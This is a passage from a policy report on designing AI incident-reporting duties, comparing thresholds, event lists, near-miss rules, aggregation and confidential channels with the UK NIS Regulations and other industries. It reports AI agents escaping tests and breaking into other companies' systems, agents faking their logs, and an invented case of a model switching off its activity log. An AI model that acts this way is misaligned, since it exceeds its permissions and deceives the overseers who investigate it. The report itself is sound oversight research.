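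Developers that run models on their own servers can also keep central logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases the company found when it searched its past tests for incidents similar to the one OpenAI disclosed in July. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which the model could have reached the internet, so about one run in 47,000 led to an intrusion. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts later found a fourth case. A water company that learned of a new kind of intrusion could seldom check its past operations so thoroughly.

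Logs raise *d* only if a company searches them and they still exist. Anthropic began its review because another company had announced a breach, and it did not discover the fourth case, from January, until August. Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If the earliest of the three cases, from April, had happened in an ordinary customer's session under the 30-day rule, the log would have been deleted by July.

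Logs are also not always accurate, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead incident investigators.

Finally, investigators can run the same model again. Nobody can repeat a power station's failure under the original conditions, but a developer that has kept the exact version of a model, its settings and its inputs can come close. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping these for that reason. Because a model's output varies, one repeat may show nothing. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 repeats is

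1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and it takes about 3,000 repeats to reach 95%. Investigators would also need to recreate the websites and tools that the agent used, which may have changed.

Re-running a model could show that an apparent one-off is likely to happen again, which would make a report of a minor AI incident much more valuable than a report of a similarly minor incident under the NIS Regulations. It would not directly increase the number of reports.

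### How the differences combine

| Difference from critical infrastructure | Reporting gap compared with NIS | Share mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Harm while the service runs normally | Larger under a continuity test | *t* |
| Harm to third parties | Larger | *t* and *d* |
| Small failures across many deployers | Larger, unless the developer adds them up | *t* and *d* |
| Testing and internal use | Larger | *c* |
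| Uncertain attribution | Larger | *t* and *d* |
| Open-weight models | Larger if only developers must report | *d* |
| Few frontier developers | Smaller | *c* |
| Central logs | Smaller if developers keep and search them | *d* |
| Re-running the same model | Little direct effect | None |

These effects do not cancel out, because they apply to different incidents. Central logs help when a closed model escapes from a test, for example, but not when someone misuses a downloaded one. The UK's ratio of 30 reports to 89 incidents is therefore not even a rough guide for AI.

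### What each duty is meant to protect

A defender of the NIS Regulations could argue that it is not a defect that fewer incidents are reported under them than the NCSC counts. Parliament wanted to keep hospitals open and water running, so it required reports when those services were disrupted. On this view, the NCSC counts more incidents because its remit is wider.

This is a good defence of operators, since a company that does not report a spy's intrusion may have followed the law exactly. It is less convincing as a defence of the threshold, because an intruder who learns how a control system works today may shut it down next year. Even a law concerned only with continuity therefore has reason to require early reports. The government also considered the definition too narrow, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys's description of its plans for the Bill.

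For AI, the answer depends on why lawmakers want the reports. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's aims for the AI Act's reporting duty on high-risk systems are early detection of risks, accountability, swift intervention and public confidence.

If accountability is the main aim, a threshold based on harm is reasonable, because the authority needs to know whom an AI system has hurt and who was responsible. A break-in that injured nobody and cost little could be left to the police and the civil courts.

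The same threshold works badly for early detection because the report arrives after the damage. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments will learn little new if only mass casualties or enormous losses are reportable. Minor events are also far more common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that collected reports only of major harm would have missed almost all the incidents it could have learned from.

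Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because fear of punishment discourages candour. Lawmakers may therefore have to prioritise one aim or set up separate channels for each.

California intended its law to help the state respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and LawAI reads the EU's duty as a way to tell the AI Office about systemic risks while they are developing. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company is the kind of event those aims concern, so a threshold that excludes it defeats much of the purpose of an AI reporting law. The continuity test in the NIS Regulations, by contrast, can miss espionage and still do most of what Parliament designed it to do. A government could decide that an AI reporting duty should protect only lives and essential services, in which case a year with no reports might be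 good news.

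## Ways to design the duty so that fewer incidents are missed

A government that wants early warning of AI failures could lower the significance threshold, but lawmakers have reasons to keep it high. They can also change what kind of event triggers a report, who judges the event and who receives the report.

### The case for a high threshold

An authority can read only a limited number of reports, though some handle many. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary scheme in the United States, has received over two million since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. AI could produce even more. Anthropic's search for intrusions by its models covered about 481 million transcripts. If one in 10,000 had contained a reportable fault, Anthropic alone would have had to send about 48,000 reports.

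The UK's experience is more reassuring, because lower thresholds for internet infrastructure and digital services brought in few extra reports. But those thresholds still excluded most small faults, so they are a poor guide to how many reports a rule covering all unusual model behaviour would bring in.

Companies also need to know exactly what the law requires, especially if they face penalties. A threshold of 50 casualties is easy to apply, while a broader duty can take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

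However, a low threshold can be as clear as a high one. It is easier to tell whether an AI agent entered another organisation's computers without permission than whether it "materially increased" catastrophic risk, as SB 53 requires. Precise wording can also create loopholes. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

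Cost is a weaker objection to low thresholds for frontier developers. The UK government estimates that the staff time for one report costs £89, and a developer would presumably investigate a serious failure anyway. Overlapping duties may be a bigger burden than low thresholds. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents.

The worry that trivial reports would bury the important ones is harder to dismiss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. At that rate, an authority that receives ten reports of harm a year could also receive 3,000 reports of near misses. Many would be useful, but only if someone has the time and knowledge to pick them out.

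### What nine other industries do

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems on seven dimensions across nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside groups, government bodies |
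| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard in the system, exposure to that hazard, a near miss, or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

A significance threshold is mostly about how far the risk has developed and how severe the harm is. Two laws with the same threshold can therefore lead to very different information being reported, depending on who reports and whether they fear punishment.

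Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, as it does under most AI laws, and it can supply most of what an authority knows. One analysis estimated that device manufacturers submitted 90% of the reports in a central database at the US drug regulator because the law required them to. Most of the industries also have other channels that collect the rest, which AI largely lacks. Researchers estimate that the American aviation regulator, the FAA, receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One system supplies most of those reports, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff account for 7%.

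Wei and Heim concluded that a good threshold captures most new hazards without overwhelming the reporting system, and that it is unclear which way of defining incidents would suit AI. They chose industries with well-established reporting systems and did not weigh the costs against the benefits. Their study is good evidence that certain designs are workable, but it cannot show which works best.

### A list of events that always count

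A law can name types of event and require a report whenever one occurs, regardless of severity. Under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a similar list of three events for AI: a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model's weights; or the developer loses control of a model. They argue that an event belongs on such a list if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and nobody can see both the event and the resulting harm. Theft of weights fits the last condition well, because the developer sees only the theft and the eventual victim sees only the harm.

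A list of reportable events leaves companies less room to argue that an event was not serious, but it misses events that its drafters did not foresee. A list from 2024 might well have included the theft of model weights, but probably not agents that take over a dormant website and use it as a forum. Lawmakers could let an agency update the list, much as the ICO can revise its own thresholds, but someone would still have to define "loss of control".

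### Harm that could have happened

A "capable of causing" test, like the one in the UK Bill, covers unforeseen kinds of incident better because the company considers what an event could have led to, whatever kind of event it was. But a great many AI events could have led to harm. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose and the user recognises the mistake, the answer was still capable of causing a death. Lawmakers could limit the duty to events that were likely to cause harm, but a developer might then argue that a theft of model weights was unlikely to hurt anyone.

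Gomez and colleagues propose a narrower near-miss duty, which would count an event only if it nearly caused harm and revealed a type of failure that affects other systems or countries. One of their examples is Moltbook, a platform for AI agents that left a database exposed. Security researchers got in within three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. The damage was limited, but a criminal could have taken the same data.

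Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary in other industries, although Wei and Heim say it could be mandatory. They found broad agreement that organisations should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since nobody was harmed. International aviation rules likewise require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

### Adding up related incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. Under its rules, a firm must combine incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues list some of the thresholds that help decide whether an incident is major:

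- more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in two or more EU countries;
- a financial impact above €100,000.

If one software fault hit 3,000 different clients on each of 40 occasions, no single occasion would pass the threshold for clients, but the total of 120,000 would.

SB 53 has no such rule. Gomez and colleagues use the chatbot Grok as an example of what can be missed without one. Its users created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. On a five-point severity scale, one image might score 2 or 3, but millions of them together would score 4 or 5.

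An AI version of the rule would need a narrow definition of a shared cause. Under a loose definition, every mistake by one model has the same cause, and a developer could end up with a single incident that never stops growing. Gomez and colleagues propose matching incidents by technical fault, capability involved or context, with different time limits for each.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If this figure triggered a duty to report, the duty would apply all the time. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud, by setting a normal rate and reporting when losses rise too far above it. If the tolerance were 10%, OpenAI would have to report once another 50,000 people a week showed these signs. *When should an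 AI incident trigger an international response* also calls for setting acceptable baselines and deciding how large a change should count. Without agreed definitions, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline.

### A confidential channel like aviation's

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects information that mandatory aviation reports miss. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also consulted the industry early in designing the system. According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has turned up safety information that no other source had.

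The American rail regulator tried to copy this with a scheme also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The 23 may carry more than their share of traffic, but an independent recipient was not enough to persuade most companies to join.

AI may turn out to be more like rail. Besides the competition between developers, Wei and Heim point out that unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes, hardly exist in AI. Legal protection might encourage reporting. In a survey of health-care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. But the survey only covers what doctors said they would do, and a company worried about its market share might respond differently.

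The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing agreement between frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much they use it, and sharing information between companies does not inform the government.

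IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. The deposit might keep companies from leaving, as some railways did, but it would not make them join.

### Letting the authority decide what is significant

A law could require companies to send a short factual notice of every event of a certain kind and let officials, rather than the company, decide which were significant. English health care already works a little like this in practice, since officials judge most of the reports they receive to be below the threshold.

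Moving the judgement to officials achieves little if they must apply the same narrow definition. For example, Cal OES considered the Hugging Face breach and concluded that SB 53 did not cover it. The duty would miss fewer incidents if it required notice before anyone had judged how serious the event was. Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that could make them look bad, which is a reason to send notices to an agency that does not regulate the industry.

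The agency would need a good way to sort the reports it received. The Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53 includes this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote the guide, and one of them has since joined Cal OES.

Reporting in stages, as the UK Bill would require, would make sorting reports easier, especially if officials asked for a full account only where the first notice worried them. Officials would also need to pass reports on. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact that takes reports of many kinds of accident and routes them to the right agency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out a similar aim for AI in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which says that information people can act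 on should reach the right recipients in time.

### How one set of criteria performed on past incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried their own criteria on ten AI incidents. The criteria were meant to identify incidents that needed an international response, so the threshold was higher than for a report to a national authority.

An assessor works through eight criteria in order. The assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it was military. The assessor then compares the incident with a list of events that always count, searches for related incidents, and considers how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is irreversible. The last criterion catches near misses.

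| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by state-backed hackers using Claude; the Grok images; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; Russian websites seeding AI training data with propaganda |
| Alert other countries (2) | The exposed Moltbook database; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

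Four of the five escalations depended at least partly on adding cases together, while the cyber-espionage triggered escalation immediately. Without adding cases together, the Grok images and the psychological harm would have looked like many small events. Even with cases combined, neither reached the required grade in any one category of harm when the researchers used numerical definitions of severity. The researchers still count both as escalations, so the result rests partly on their judgement.

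The criteria excluded the school shooting because AI did not cause it, but a national authority might well want to know that a developer's systems had flagged a dangerous user and nobody had acted. A duty that covers only incidents caused by models will miss cases where companies mishandle the information they hold.

The exercise covered only ten incidents, chosen and graded by the people who wrote the criteria, so it cannot show how often the criteria would fail in use. It is more useful for finding their weak points. Gomez and colleagues trace most of these to missing definitions and data, which rewriting the trigger would not fix.

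### What GovAI and CSET would combine

Most proposals combine several of these designs. The table below matches the seven recommendations in GovAI's September 2026 policy brief to the steps in the formula from the first section.

| GovAI's recommendation | Step it would mainly affect |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Threshold (*t*) |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Coverage (*c*) and threshold (*t*) |
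| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | After the report |
| Make it easier to establish whose agent was involved | Detection (*d*) |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Detection (*d*) and investigation |
| Try out legal protection for early and candid reports | Reporting (*r*) |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | After the report |

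Only two of the seven concern what the threshold covers. The phrase "sufficiently serious" adds a second threshold, for investigations, which is sensible because reading a report takes much less work than investigating an incident. A regime could set a low threshold for notices and a high one for investigations.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) supports the recommendations on evidence. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. A developer may therefore report an incident promptly but no longer have the logs needed to investigate it.

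*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, focuses more on who can report. It proposes three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have a simple way to report what they saw. All three channels would use the same basic categories so that officials could compare the reports. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents, as accident boards do in transport.

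This design is based on what happens when a sector relies on a single reporting channel. Voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, while cybersecurity has moved towards mandatory rules. For AI, the public channel could help with incidents the developer cannot see, such as harm from a downloaded model.

### Where the proposals disagree

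They differ most over whether to make near-miss reports compulsory. GovAI would require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposed a voluntary hub even for serious risks and harms, partly to avoid holding back useful applications of AI. Evidence from other industries does not settle the question. Voluntary reporting has worked in aviation, failed to attract most railways and varied widely between UK sectors. In the AI incidents of 2026, some developers came forward unprompted, while others did so only after a journalist contacted them.

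They also differ on how the company should relate to whoever receives its reports. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that developers notify a government agency, which would then get them to improve their security and safety procedures. That gives the agency power over the company, and Wei and Heim found that a recipient without such power tends to be trusted more. They also found that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability. CSET's separate investigation agency is one way to divide these roles.

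Researchers also disagree about timing. Gomez and colleagues want agreed categories and measures of harm before anyone relies on new triggers, while GovAI calls better reporting an urgent task. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step that can produce evidence for later rules. Waiting for complete definitions would be risky, given how long the US has spent trying to define a cyber incident. The concern Gomez and colleagues raise also applies mainly to harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An AI agent's break-in at another company can be recognised without a new measure of psychological harm.

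GovAI concentrates on frontier developers, whereas others would extend reporting beyond them. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane points to failures in the UK government's own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits. A duty on developers alone might never reveal these failures, whatever its threshold.

### Three designs applied to ten invented incidents

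A made-up example can show the tradeoff between missing incidents and receiving minor reports. Suppose one frontier developer has ten kinds of incident in a year. Seven matter and happen once each, and three are minor and happen often. The developer notices every incident and obeys the law, so any difference in what it reports comes from the design of the duty.

- **Harm only.** The developer reports a death, a serious injury, damage above £1 million or the interruption of an essential service.
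- **Potential harm.** It reports the same harms, and any event that was capable of causing them.
- **Event list plus voluntary channel.** It reports the same harms and four named events: a model enters another organisation's computers without permission, someone steals a model's weights, a model evades monitoring, or an agent leaves its test environment. Staff can report anything else in confidence.

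| Invented incident | Times a year | Harm only | Potential harm | Event list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's advice on a drug dose kills a patient | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent deletes a customer's records, at a cost of £3 million | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent escapes a test and gains control of another company's servers | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intruder copies a model's weights | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
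| Model switches off its activity log during a coding task | 1 | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Engineer stops an agent just before it shuts down a hospital's systems | 1 | No | Yes | Voluntary |
| Update makes a chatbot slightly more likely to encourage delusions | 1 | No | Arguable | Voluntary |
| Chatbot suggests mixing dangerous cleaning products, but the user knows better | 2,000 | No | Yes | Voluntary |
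| Agent leaves a test to open a harmless public web page | 40 | No | No | Yes |
| Agent sends someone a duplicate email | 3,000 | No | No | Voluntary |

If staff used the voluntary channel to report half of the important incidents that are not on the list and 1% of the minor ones, that would add, on average, one important report and 50 minor ones.

| Design | Important incidents reported, out of 7 | Minor reports |
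|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 2 | 0 |
| Potential harm | 5 to 7 | 2,000 |
| Event list alone | 5 | 40 |
| Event list plus voluntary channel | 6 | 90 |

The harm-only rule produces no wasted reports but misses five of the seven incidents that matter. The potential-harm rule may catch all seven, but fewer than one report in 250 concerns any of them. With the list and the voluntary channel, one report in 16 does.

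These results depend heavily on the invented figures. Nearly all the minor reports under the potential-harm rule come from one common type of bad answer. If the developer could combine these reports into quarterly totals, 2,000 reports would become four. Or it could report only unusual rises in their rate, as Gomez and colleagues suggest for continuing harms.

The comparison also favors the event list unfairly, because its four named events resemble incidents that happened in 2026. The list would miss a new kind of failure until someone amended it, whereas the potential-harm rule would cover it at once. If staff did not trust the voluntary channel, the list would catch five incidents instead of six. An adding-up rule could cover the delusions without relying on voluntary reports, if the developer measured them.

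### What a threshold cannot fix

The example assumed that the developer noticed every incident, but Matias and Zhang recount that other developers discovered incidents like OpenAI's only after OpenAI's became public. They also point out that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, where a developer may have no record of what the agents do.

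Gomez and colleagues observe that almost only developers can see the early signs of most types of AI incident, and that developers have the least incentive to report them. They use this to argue for a mandatory duty, but it is also a reason to let outsiders look for those signs. California has recently passed laws on independent organisations that assess AI systems and on a state register of AI auditors, according to its Governor. Outside assessors might find incidents that a company had missed, if they can see its logs.

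Lowering the threshold does not make a reluctant company comply, and it increases the number of reportable incidents that the company could hide. Employees are often the only people who could reveal these incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 left fewer workers eligible for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards. Companies may also keep fewer records of incidents. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms sometimes do this because they fear that the records will be used against them in court. Rules on what data companies must preserve would address this problem more directly than a lower threshold would.

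Researchers may see none of the extra information. California's exemption from public records law covers employees' reports and developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, as well as incident reports, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report could show criminals how to repeat an attack. But outsiders would need at least the number of reports, the types of incident and the number of incidents that officials judged to be below the threshold. Without that last number, nobody could make the same comparison for AI that Ali and Hicks made possible for the NIS Regulations.

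The UK could start with AI systems that the government runs. Shaffer Shane recommends extending the standard that public bodies already use to publish details of their algorithms, so that they also report incidents in their use of AI. Those reports could be public from the start and would not depend on persuading a private company to disclose anything.
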